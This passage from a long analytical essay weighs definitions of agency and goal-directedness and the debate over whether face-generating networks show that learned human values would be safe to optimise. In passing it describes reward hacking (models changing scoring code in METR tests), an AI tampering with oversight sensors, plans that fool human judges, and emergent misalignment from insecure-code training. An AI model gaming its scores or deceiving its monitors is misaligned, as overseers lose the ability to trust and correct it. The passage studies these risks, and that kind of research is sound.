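Each pass of a reasoning model proposes the next step in an amortised way, but the sequence of steps can amount to direct optimisation. If the model proposes three proofs, checks each one and keeps the one that works, the whole procedure searches by an explicit standard, whether or not any single pass does. Writing out a familiar method line by line is closer to looking up a stored answer.

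## Definitions of an agent, and which models meet them

A program that finds the square root of two is an optimiser by several definitions, but hardly anyone would call it an agent, because it affects nothing outside its own memory. Most writers therefore treat agency as narrower than optimisation. An agent has to act on its surroundings, and its goals have to explain those actions. A system can also seem like an agent without being an optimiser. If a program plays a board game from a table of stored moves, its opponent would be wise to treat it as a player who wants to win, but it is not an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense because it runs no search.

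### Predicting a system from its goals

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a way to predict what a system will do, which he called the intentional stance. We work out what the system ought to believe, given what it has been exposed to, and what it ought to want. Then we predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants, given those beliefs. For a chess program, this works better than assuming only that the program works as its makers intended. That assumption lets us predict when an alarm clock will ring, even if we don't know whether it runs on springs or a battery, but knowing that a program is designed to play chess doesn't tell us its next move. Assuming that the program wants to win rules out nearly all the legal moves in most positions, because only about half a dozen are worth considering.

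Dennett argued in *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) that any system this method predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs and desires in the full sense, "whatever its innards". The prediction must also tell us something new, and Yudkowsky set a similar condition for calling anything an optimiser. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is fails this test, because we already knew it would stay put.

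A thermostat only just qualifies. The same device could control the water level in a tank if we connected it to different equipment, so it is generous to credit it with beliefs about heat. Dennett imagines giving it several ways of sensing the cold, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. With each addition, the device would suit fewer other jobs, and it would make more sense to say that its beliefs are about the temperature of a particular room.

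Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the idea into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that gives an output for each input, and an agent by the goal it pursues. If the two descriptions start with equal odds, then

P(agent) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, it chooses each move based on its previous move and what is in front of it. As an agent, it heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes.

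Suppose the triangle moves ten squares in a straight line to the red balloon, and each step is the single best move for reaching that balloon and a bad one for reaching the others. Their formulas give this path a probability of about 1/44 if the triangle is an agent and 1/286 if it is a device, so it is 87% likely to be an agent. A device could easily do the same by following the rule "keep going while the way is clear". If the route winds around walls, so that the triangle meets five different situations twice each, a device needs a suitable rule for all five. The probability of the path then falls to 1/100,000 for a device, and the triangle is more than 99.9% likely to be an agent.

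By this test, a system can be an agent without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network playing without tree search. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot of its behaviour.

### Changing course when consequences change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A stone that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

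In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Ice makes it slip in the opposite direction 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. The mouse counts as an agent because it will start going left if experimenters change the odds so that the cheese is usually there and give it enough trials to notice.

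Similar experiments can separate the mouse's goal from its means. The mouse also adapts to changes in the ice, for instance by aiming left when the ice usually carries it right. But if the experimenters hand out cheese wherever the mouse ends up, it stops adapting, so its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the device on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. A trained policy with fixed weights is generally not an agent, but the policy together with its training process is, since training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. They think simple agents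 often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

A bottle cap and its designer also pass the test together, so we can infer little about what a system will do on its own from the fact that it and its makers pass.

Kenton and colleagues also apply their definition to a value function. In actor-critic training, one network, the critic, forecasts the reward for each possible action, and another, the actor, picks the action with the highest forecast. They model the two as separate agents. The actor's utility is the forecast Y for the action it picks, while the critic's is

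W = −(R − Y)²

where R is the reward that follows. If the critic forecasts 0.7 and the reward is 1, the critic's utility is −0.09. During training, then, the critic is an agent whose goal is accuracy rather than high reward.

Taken literally, this goal would encourage the critic to manipulate the actor. Suppose one action always earns 0, while another earns 0 or 2 with equal probability. An accurate critic forecasts 0 and 1, so the actor takes the risky action and the critic's forecast is always wrong by 1. A critic that forecast 0 and −1 would steer the actor to the safe action, and its forecast for that action would always be right. Ordinary training doesn't teach the critic to do this, because it only moves each forecast towards the reward that followed and doesn't account for the forecast's effect on the actor's choice. The formal model therefore makes the critic more manipulative than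 it normally is.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function U than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single choice among n options, the measure is

the maximum over β of E[log π(a)] − log(1/n), where π(a) ∝ exp(β U(a))

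Here E is the average over the choices a that the system actually makes, and β measures how reliably the imagined agent picks the better option, from 0 for random choice to infinity for perfect choice.

Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. With the best-fitting β, the model also predicts 80%. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always goes away from it gets the same score, because that behaviour is equally unlikely to happen by chance.

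A system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, and tends to score lower for easy goals than for hard ones. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid with a cliff and a gusty wind. The best policy for reaching one particular square scored 37.8, while the best for reaching any of four squares scored 18.9, since more policies do well at the easier task. When they searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, instead of using the official one, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal fitted it better.

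A system's goal-directedness score depends on which variables we choose. With a flexible enough set of utility functions, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for goal-directedness towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful. The score also describes only the situations in which we observe the system. For example, it cannot distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants to reach the right-hand wall if the cheese is always by that wall.

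They made their measure partly to improve on Kenton and colleagues' *Discovering Agents*, whose test requires us to label some variables as "mechanisms", such as the rule that determines where the cheese goes. The mouse counts as an agent only if the diagram includes these labels. However, *Discovering Agents* tests what happens when the environment changes, which could distinguish the mouse's real goal from one that merely coincides with it.

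Looking inside the system might also help. Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) combines the intentional stance with evidence from a model's internal activations. But experimenters still have to define a goal-directed model first to know which activations to compare.

### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none may behave just like one that is wandering about. If a mouse wants to reach a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it turns, every move serves that goal equally well.

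The measure gives zero in both cases, provided that in the model of the maze, the mouse's choices make no difference. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. This is true, but it isn't a problem for the measure, because a score of zero means that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal, and behaviour provides no such evidence when there is no cheese to find.

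The question of how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar might want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and its behaviour in one maze fits all three. However, the measure requires experimenters to state which goal they are testing, and they can add bread to the maze to find out whether the mouse wants cheese in particular or any food. The experimenters choose the goal, but the score depends on what the mouse does.

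Dennett had given a similar answer in 1981, arguing that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works is objective. He imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone. If they did not realise that many other movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares, they would have missed a real pattern.

Rajcic and Søgaard make a stronger case about practical limits. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. The amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions, so exact measurement may be infeasible for a system that interacts with people who react to it. Nobody can test every possible goal either, so a system may score low only because nobody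 thought of the right one.

### Checklists and changing rules

Some researchers define agents by a list of features. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, complains that people apply the word to everything from robots playing hide-and-seek to chains of language models that make medical decisions. Bent proposes three minimum requirements:

- The system takes actions that have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment.
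- It pursues goals by planning and carrying out several steps, and adapts its goals to the environment.
- It keeps an updated record of the state of the environment, which persists between interactions.

Basic chatbots do not meet the criterion for having an effect, and models that treat each input separately do not meet the criterion for keeping a record. Systems that meet the criteria are then graded separately on interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, complexity of goals and coherence over time.

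The list is easy to apply to products but poorly suited to safety arguments. AlphaGo's policy network does not qualify as an agent on its own if it only reacts to the current position, however well it plays. Taken literally, the requirement for adaptable goals also excludes a machine that plans very well in pursuit of one fixed goal, which is the kind many safety researchers worry about most.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, want a requirement for agency that does not depend on the observer. They sort systems by how they process information. Class I systems react to the current input, and Class II systems also have a memory but follow fixed rules. In Class III systems, the system's own activity changes the rules. They hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of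 them are, and none of the thermostats they discuss is in Class III.

This approach does not remove the observer's choices either, because the distinction between a changing rule and a changing memory depends on how we describe the system. If we count a network's weights as part of its rule, the network seems to reach Class III during training but not when its weights are fixed. But if we treat the weights as its memory and gradient descent as the rule, the rule never changes during training.

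### Pseudo-agents

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), the essay that prompted Cannell and Gao's exchange, also discusses what kind of agency matters for safety. It starts from utility maximisation, which means always doing whatever best serves one fixed utility function, given one's beliefs. A maximiser has a reason to control anything that could help, so even harmless-sounding goals can bring it into conflict with others. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone else who wants everything to be a cube could settle for red cubes, but they would still compete for the energy needed to make them.

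Exact maximisation takes far too much computation for any real system. Grace therefore uses "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without being a maximiser, including people. Pseudo-agents fall along something like a spectrum, with a thermostat at one end, a thermostat that also operates the windows further along, and a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit near the other end.

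A weak pseudo-agent makes an outcome much more likely but resembles a maximiser even less than people do. Grace imagines a household robot made of a vast number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". If its designers chose the reflexes well, the house would usually end up tidy. But the robot would not look for strange new ways to keep the house tidy, and nothing would push the robot to become more consistent unless one of its reflexes happened to.

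Becoming more consistent can also be difficult. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, and prefers oranges to pears, but also prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular.

AI developers have reasons to want something less than a maximiser. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. If maximisers tend to cause damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers will similarly prefer predictable software. But a system that works out its own strategy saves its owner from having to do so. The reflex robot shows that weak pseudo-agents are possible, but its designers would have to foresee every situation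 it meets, so it doesn't show that such systems can do everything people will want.

### Language models as simulators

A language model trained only to predict text, known as a base model, is hard to place on this spectrum. It can continue a speech by a ruthless general or a recipe for soup, depending on the prompt. Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, proposes calling the model a simulator and the characters and processes in its text simulacra. On this view, a simulacrum can be an agent even though the simulator is not. The model is comparable to the laws of physics, which govern both people, who have goals, and rocks, which do not.

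Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds made a similar proposal in *Role play with large language models* (2023) and illustrated it with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says that it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. A person would have chosen an object at the start, but the model can still continue as any of several possible players. Shanahan and colleagues do not find this especially reassuring, because a model playing a character determined to survive could do real harm if it can send emails or spend money.

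The simulator view makes the testable prediction that a model will blunder more often after it has already blundered, whereas a player trying to win would have no reason to play worse after a mistake. Suppose half the games in a chess dataset are by experts, who blunder on 2% of their moves, and half are by beginners, who blunder on 20%. A perfect imitator that has no information about the player will blunder 11% of the time. After one blunder, the player is 91% likely to be a beginner, and the chance that the imitator's next move is a blunder rises to 18%.

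Critics object that the contrast between simulators and agents is misleading, because human writers have goals and a model that imitates them well will behave as if it had goals too. Defenders accept that one system can be both, but argue that what persists in a base model across prompts is its way of continuing text, not any particular goal.

Yudkowsky raised a different objection in 2023, arguing that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. A person can multiply 89 by 97 and then write "8,633 is the product of 89 and 97", but a model that predicts the sentence word by word has to factor 8,633. If the primes are large enough, no human writer could do this factoring. So a model trained to predict human text isn't necessarily limited to human abilities, even if all the characters it writes seem human.

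The summary of Conjecture's essay describes the model as a simulator only insofar as it is "inner-aligned", meaning that it does what its training objective rewards. If training had produced a mesa-optimiser that predicted text well for its own purposes, the model would be an agent pretending to be a simulator. Calling the model a simulator is therefore not evidence against this possibility.

### Training after imitation

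Most people use language models that have had further training. Developers usually begin with examples of a helpful assistant, then use reinforcement learning to reward preferred answers and successful results. The examples mainly narrow the range of characters that the model plays. Rewarding results can change more than that. For example, AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, had no human players to imitate, so nothing trained it to follow one blunder with another.

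People commonly describe a model after this training either as still a simulator, but one that now nearly always plays one character, or as something that has become an agent and uses a simulator's abilities for its own ends. There is no sharp line between the two, just as there is none between conditioning and maximising. The less a developer penalises departures from the base distribution, the less the model imitates and the more it does whatever earns reward.

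Some of the best evidence that characters matter comes from a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then sometimes gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. This largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. The code was the same in both cases, but it suggested a malicious author only when the user hadn't asked for the flaws.

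In 2026, Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic used results like these to support their persona selection model. On this account, a model learns to portray many characters from its original training text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. To predict the effects of further training, we should therefore ask what sort of character would behave as shown in the training examples. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the underlying network also has goals of its own. Extended reinforcement learning on difficult tasks could make the account less accurate, because it rewards any behaviour that works, even if it suits no character in the original text.

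### Five cases

| Case | Predictable from beliefs and goals | Adapts to changed consequences | Measured goal-directedness | Bent's checklist | Pseudo-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen face generator | No, a simpler description will do | No | High for making faces, none for choosing among them | No | No |
| The same generator in training | Partly | Yes, together with its training algorithm | Some, for fooling the discriminator | No, it does not plan | A weak one |
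| Value function | No | Only together with its training algorithm | High for accuracy, none for good outcomes | No | No |
| Base language model | Its characters are | Its characters may | Uninformative for its own text | No | Only its characters |
| Language model with tools and memory | Often | Yes, if it notices the change | Depends on the task tested | Yes, if it plans | Yes |

The toy generator of ten-bit pictures explains the odd result for the frozen generator. If the goal is to output a face, the best-fitting agent picks evenly among the four faces, as the generator does. The generator therefore scores 8 bits out of a possible 10, the same as its optimisation power compared with random strings. But this goal concerns only the generator's own output, a kind of test MacDermott and colleagues advise against. If the four faces are the only options, the generator scores zero for every preference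 among them.

If the discriminator starts to reject faces with glasses during training, the training algorithm will make the generator produce fewer of them, so the generator and its training algorithm pass Kenton and colleagues' test. However, the generator's environment consists only of the discriminator. If the discriminator eventually gives every picture a 50% chance of being real, no picture fools it better than any other, so the generator's measured goal-directedness towards fooling it is zero, as it is for the mouse near the black hole.

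The verdicts on the value function assume that nothing acts on its scores. If a Q-function is combined with code that picks the highest-scoring action, the combination's behaviour can be highly predictable from its goals, even with frozen weights. But if the combination cannot learn, it still fails the test of changed consequences. For example, if someone reverses the controls of a game, it will keep pressing the buttons that used to work.

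A base language model can write a story in which a bridge has collapsed and a traveller takes the ferry instead. The traveller adapts to a change in the world, while the model goes on predicting text by the same rule. This difference matters much less when the model runs in a loop with tools and memory. Suppose a program prompts a language model to book a train ticket, carries out the clicks it suggests and shows it the results. If the website swaps what the "book" and "cancel" buttons do but keeps their labels, a good system will notice the cancelled booking, record this and press the other button. Its weights are as fixed as the face generator's, but its behaviour changes because the consequences of its actions have changed. The loop as a whole is trying to get the ticket, whether we attribute that goal to the network or to a character it is playing.

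## The argument from face generators

While defending an argument about faces, Cannell said that neither function is an optimiser. The argument comes from the essay that started the exchange, in which Grace listed gaps in the usual case for expecting superhuman AI to cause a catastrophe. One gap concerns the claim that an AI would need to have human values almost exactly right. Grace pointed out that networks already get human faces right, although faces are also complicated and easy to spoil.

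### Noses and boredom

In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, meaning that leaving out a single part of it could make the future nearly worthless. In one of his examples, an AI that shared every human value except the wish for variety might fill the future with one wonderful moment repeated over and over.

Grace answered that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But networks that learn from photographs don't make that sort of mistake. Almost every picture on a website of StyleGAN faces looked normal, although Grace did once get a face made of green goo. The argument has four steps:

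1. Faces are fragile, since removing one feature ruins them.
2. Networks nevertheless learn to produce faces with all their features.
3. Networks can probably learn human values in the same way, without leaving out anything essential.
4. The small errors that remain would not make the future worthless.

The toy world of ten-bit pictures supports the first two steps. Its faces are fragile, because changing any one bit destroys the symmetry that makes a string a face. Yet the toy generator, which learned from twenty examples, never gets a bit wrong. So something can be fragile and still easy to learn. cfoster0, who had posted the all-zero StyleGAN face, thought this was Grace's whole point, and that it did not require building a face classifier that nobody could fool.

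Few people disputed these two steps. In a recorded conversation with Ronny Fernandez about the essay, the researcher Ege Erdil said that networks obviously learn complicated functions, and that nobody would worry about them otherwise. Cannell replied that this was not obvious when Yudkowsky was writing. The disagreement is mainly about steps 3 and 4.

### The most face-like picture

Soares replied to Grace on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally facelike image looks human". Asked to explain, Soares said that AIs can work out what a face is, but that the most face-like thing they could produce would not look much like a human face.

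If "most face-like" means the generator's most probable output, the all-zero face is some evidence against Soares. But the phrase more naturally means the picture that scores highest with a face classifier or a GAN's discriminator, in which case Soares is probably right. DeepDream made its pictures by maximising a network's scores in this way. Erdil described the same failure in protein design, where researchers trained a network to predict a property of a protein from its structure, searched for the structure with the best prediction, and got garbage.

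Cannell objected that diffusion models never search for the highest-scoring picture, however much computing power they use. This is true of plain sampling, where taking more and smaller denoising steps brings the output closer to the distribution the network has learned. It is less true of guided sampling. Gao pointed out that classifier guidance pushes pictures towards a high score, and that they stay realistic because the generator keeps them close to ordinary photographs.

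Soares's reply therefore doesn't refute step 2, which is about generating faces. Its relevance depends on whether an AI with human values would resemble the generator or a program that searches for the picture the classifier scores highest.

### What people want a value function for

Gao thought Grace's comparison paired two unlike things. The face generator draws samples from a distribution of faces, so its counterpart would draw samples from a distribution of possible futures. But people want function B to score futures so that they can choose ones with high scores. B then has to be accurate about whatever futures the choosing procedure finds, including ones unlike any in its training data.

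This affects what counts as a small error in step 4. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree with Grace that some errors are harmless. Suppose that no outcome's score differs from its true utility by more than ε, and that the best possible outcome has utility u. That outcome's score is at least u − ε. The outcome that a search picks must score at least as high, and its true utility is at most ε below its score, so it is worth at least

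u − 2ε

In the toy world, suppose the true utility is 1 for a face and 0 for anything else. If no score is off by more than 0.1, every face scores at least 0.9 and every other string at most 0.1, so a search always finds a face. The actual table is wrong about only one string, so its average error is 0.002, but the search returns that string.

Step 4 is therefore sound if "small" describes the largest error, but not if it describes the average error, which is what training and ordinary testing mostly measure. Jenner and Treutlein expect mistakes like those in the toy table, where scores are nearly perfect in familiar situations and completely wrong in some others. Their example is an AI that tampers with all the sensors people use to check on it, so that everything looks fine when it is not. A function trained on people's judgements could give this situation a very high score.

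Grace also observed that people's values differ without causing catastrophe. Jenner and Treutlein replied that nearly everyone would dislike the tampered sensors if they knew about them, so disagreements between people are not the kind of error that matters here. Fernandez proposed measuring the difference between two people's values by how much one would lose if the other's utility function determined the whole future. Erdil expected the loss to be very large even between the two of them. If that is right, people get along despite their differences partly because no one has that much power.

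An earlier essay by Grace on the same subject had led to a similar dispute. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, said that whether two descriptions of value are close depends on how we measure distance, and that two outcomes a network classes as similar might be very different to us. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, answered that networks seem good at learning which things are similar, and would learn human concepts better from richer data. Wentworth's main concern was that nobody could check this. He said an engineer designing the world's largest bridge would simulate it rather than rely on the record of smaller bridges. Both may have been right, because Shah was predicting what would probably happen and Wentworth was asking what anyone could guarantee.

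Most of the claims in this dispute can be true together, as the toy world shows.

| Claim | In the toy world |
|---|---|
| Grace: a network can learn fragile things | True, since the generator makes only faces |
| Soares: the highest-scoring picture is not a face | True of the value table |
| Cannell: the generator never looks for that picture | True |
| Gao: scores used for choosing must be right about rare cases | True if a program searches the whole table |
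| Cannell: neither function is an optimiser | True |

### A generator of good plans

If Gao is right that a generator and a value function are too different to compare, Grace's argument might work better with a different comparison. David Johnston, another participant in the discussion, suggested that the right counterpart to a face generator is a generator of plans that people would judge to be good. Such a generator would not search for the highest-scoring plan, just as StyleGAN doesn't search for the most face-like face.

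Cannell had in mind a similar system, a diffusion planner guided by a function that recognises good plans. Cannell thought the disagreement with Gao came partly from picturing different machines. Cannell assumed a network that had learned to plan this way, whereas the traditional picture was an explicit search algorithm applied to a learned model of the world and a utility function.

Cannell argued that the danger with a diffusion planner is a realistic plan for the wrong outcome, as if someone asked an image generator for a happy person and got a perfectly realistic picture of a corpse. In this analogy, a grotesque face corresponds to an unrealistic plan, which would fail. The dangerous kind of plan could arise if the generator became much better than the function that judges its plans. Cannell was optimistic even about this, because computers could recognise objects in photographs well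 before they could generate convincing images, which suggests that judging plans will be easier than making them.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. Image classifiers became accurate early only on ordinary photographs, and slight changes to a photograph could still fool them. Unrealistic plans can also do harm. For example, a plan to cool the climate that misjudges how clouds form might fail only after someone has carried out half of it.

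Another difficulty with Johnston's version is that a plan people judge to be good may not be good. Fernandez and Erdil agreed that this was an important difference between the two cases. People can tell almost perfectly whether a picture looks like a face, and looking like a face is all we ask of it. We have no comparable ability to judge futures. Fernandez suggested giving a future a high score only if people are confident that it is good, and a low score if they are unsure or disagree. Erdil replied that an AI could still propose futures that people confidently but wrongly judge to be good.

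Gao made the same point about a hypothetical army of perfect human labellers. If we ask an AI for something very difficult, fooling us needs to be at least as hard as doing the task. Cannell asked why an AI would try to fool anyone unless it were already deceptive. But selection can produce plans that fool people without any intention to deceive. Suppose one plan in 1,000 solves a problem, one in 100 only appears to, and the judges cannot tell the two kinds apart. A program that draws plans until the judges approve one will end up with a sham 91% of the time. If only one plan in a million solves the problem, the figure rises to 99.99%.

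Fernandez concluded that the essay had shifted the difficulty from the complexity of human values to finding out what an AI knows about the results of its plans, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Erdil agreed that this was a central obstacle, but thought fragility still mattered, because a powerful optimiser might leave no chance to correct a mistake.

### Quality and typicality

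A guided generator is safer than an unrestricted search because it stays near the distribution it learned. Gao objected that this sacrifices quality for typicality. Little quality is lost with faces, because a good picture of a face is also a typical one. But Gao thought most good futures would seem strange to us now, and that a planner confined to familiar plans could not do anything very different from what people had done before.

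In the toy world, the leaky generator produces each non-face once in 102,000 draws. Suppose one non-face is a masterpiece that deserves its score of 2, while the overrated string also scores 2 but is worthless. Because the two strings have the same score and the same probability under the generator, tilting the generator by the table cannot favour one over the other, and any limit on the pressure that keeps out the worthless string also keeps out the masterpiece. Under mild pressure (β = 0.2), the program returns each of them about 0.15% of the time and an ordinary face nearly always. Under strong pressure (β = 0.05), it returns each of them half the time.

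The same trade-off appears when plans vary continuously in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, raising the average by 5 standard deviations takes at least 12.5 nats of KL divergence from the generator. A procedure that can diverge that much could also return the same overrated plan every time, even one that the generator produces only once in 268,000 draws. Raising the average by 10 standard deviations takes at least 50 nats, and the overrated plan could then be as rare as one in 5 × 10²¹ draws.

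To make the point testable, Gao predicted the result of training a diffusion model on every kind of picture except faces and then using a classifier to guide it towards faces. Good faces would be very difficult or impossible to get, and many results would look nightmarish.

Cannell replied that a planner need not be limited to human plans. Developers can train it on plans it has tested in its own model of the world, so new kinds of plan gradually become typical. People also seem able to plan for strange futures. This answers the claim that a planner can never do anything new, but each round of training moves the planner further from the human examples that made it trustworthy, and the value function has to evaluate less familiar plans. If developers use the value function to choose plans for the next round, its errors can accumulate.

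### Retraining the value function

Cannell's answer was to keep improving the value function along with the generator. Gao's objection seemed to assume a value function that stays the same while everything around it becomes more powerful, and Cannell thought nobody would build a system like that.

GANs support Gao's view of what happens with a fixed value function. As Erdil said, a generator trained against a frozen discriminator eventually produces obviously wrong pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. But the pictures get better if both networks keep learning, which supports Cannell's view of what happens when developers can correct the value function.

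Retraining would work well in the toy world. The program returns the overrated string, someone sees that it isn't a face and corrects its score, and from then on every search returns a face. If the table overrated fifty strings, the program would return fifty non-faces before its first face. With strings of 100 bits, and one in a million of them overrated, there would be about 10²⁴ errors to find. A network can learn about many similar errors from one correction, so developers could need far fewer corrections than that, but they would have to know when they had found enough errors.

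The discriminator in a GAN also learns from a large supply of real photographs, but no such collection of good futures exists. Another commenter made the related point that in actor-critic training, the critic stops improving once people stop supplying labels, and the actor can then start to exploit its mistakes.

Correcting errors as they appear also requires the errors to be tolerable. Erdil guessed that a million pictures from the face website would include one or two very unrealistic ones. These harm nobody, and developers can learn from them. But if the system were making important decisions, a single error could be disastrous. At an error rate of one in a million, a million systems each making one decision a day would make about one error a day. Fernandez would still have been happy with that rate, having previously thought that about 70% of superhuman AIs would aim for a worthless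 future. Erdil would not, despite being less worried about AI overall than Grace.

Cannell suggested testing AIs in simulated worlds first, where mistakes do no harm. This would find many errors, but only those that arise in the simulation and that people recognise. The case that worried Gao, in which a bad result looks good, could pass the test.

### Knowing values and acting on them

Several commenters thought that step 3 missed the point for a different reason. They had always expected a superhuman AI to understand human values, just as it would understand engineering, but they worried that it would not care about those values. Cannell replied that timing matters, because developers need an accurate model of values while they can still decide what an AI pursues. Face generators are some evidence that such a model could come early enough, since they worked well long before anyone had built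 a superhuman AI, but they don't show whether developers can make an AI act on the model.

Turner questioned an assumption that Soares and Gao seemed to share, that an agent with a value function will look for whatever scores highest on it. Turner argued that a well-built agent need not try to maximise the output of its own evaluator. In an essay from late 2022, Turner imagined a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. A child who cares about working hard has no reason to trick her, but a child who cares only about her opinion of how hard it works does. Turner thought that many proposals for safe AI would amount to raising the second kind of child and then trying to make the mother impossible to fool.

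An agent of the first kind would treat its own scores as evidence, which can be unreliable. Suppose that the true quality of plans varies with a standard deviation of 1. A familiar plan scores 2 points above average, and scores for familiar plans have a typical error of 0.5. A strange plan scores 3 points above average, but scores for strange plans have a typical error of 2. The best estimates of their true quality are

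2 × 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 1.6 and 3 × 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.6

The agent should therefore choose the familiar plan, even though the strange one has a higher score. The agent needs no outside rule about how typical a plan should be, and it would still choose a strange plan if it had good reason to trust the score.

Turner's objection shows that a learned value function does not inevitably lead to Soares's most face-like picture. But the calculation works only if the agent knows how unreliable its scores are. Its estimate of their reliability is also a learned function, and a wide enough search will find plans for which that estimate is wrong too. The agent would have to avoid such searches as well as distrust their results, and developers would have to know how to train it to do both. The mother in Turner's example has the same problem, since praising a child for working hard could produce either kind of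 child.

### Going beyond the human examples

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where most of this discussion took place, thought that the face generator's good behaviour would not carry over to a superhuman AI. He argued that a model that samples from human data cannot do better than the humans who produced it. To do better, developers would have to use reinforcement learning, which would bring back the failures that sampling avoids. Jenner and Treutlein make a similar argument, that face generators show networks can draw samples from an existing distribution, but there are no examples of superhuman performance to learn from.

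The first part of Habryka's claim is too strong as a general rule. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained language models on chess games by players rated no higher than 1,000. When the models chose moves at a very low temperature, they reached a rating of about 1,500. Different players make different mistakes, so the most common move in a position is often better than a typical player's move. Choosing the most common move doesn't help if most players make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues also saw no comparable gain for a model trained on stronger players.

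A generator can also produce better output than its training examples if something reliable checks that output, as when a program generates many attempts at a proof and a proof checker tests each one. Both methods add selection to sampling, so they conflict with the wording of Habryka's claim more than with its main point.

The record up to 2026 mostly supports the claim that developers would need more than imitation. Developers first train leading language models to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward successful results. Reinforcement learning has also produced results that no human example contained. In 2022 AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system based on AlphaZero, found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of zeros and ones, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, with 47 multiplications instead of the 49 needed by the best method known before.

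These proofs also count against the idea that reinforcement learning always brings the failures back. Computers can check the proofs and reject arguments that merely look convincing, so in mathematics developers can select very strongly for success and still get what they wanted.

Most of what people want from AI has no such check, and the failures have returned in those cases. The experiments on over-optimised reward models are one example. Another comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which reported in June 2025 that some of the newest language models had tried to raise their scores in its tests by exploiting or changing the scoring code instead of doing the task as intended. We would expect this from systems whose training rewarded high scores, though it does not prove that reinforcement learning was the cause. People have no exact test for a good future either, so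 Habryka's objection applies to the use of AI that Grace's argument is about.

### Whether the remark about optimisers helps

Cannell's remark that neither function is an optimiser supports Grace against Soares, because it explains why a face generator can work well even if the highest-scoring face is a monster, and why more computing power does not by itself make the generator produce that monster.

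The remark makes no difference to step 4. Even if function B contained an optimiser, as TreeQN's Q-function does, and searched through possible consequences before scoring each future, people would still want to choose futures by those scores, and the scores would need to be just as accurate. Turner made a similar point in a review of the earlier dispute about fragility, arguing that the damage done by an error in an AI's values depends on what the system does with those values, so an error that is harmless in one system may be disastrous in another.

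Cannell's remark therefore leaves Grace's argument about values unchanged. Face generators are good evidence that networks can learn complicated things without leaving out the essentials, which weakens any argument for AI risk that assumes they cannot. To reach step 4, Grace would also need evidence that learned scores stay accurate under as much selection as people will apply, or that people can get what they want from AI with much less selection.

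## Safety proposals that rely on models which do not optimise

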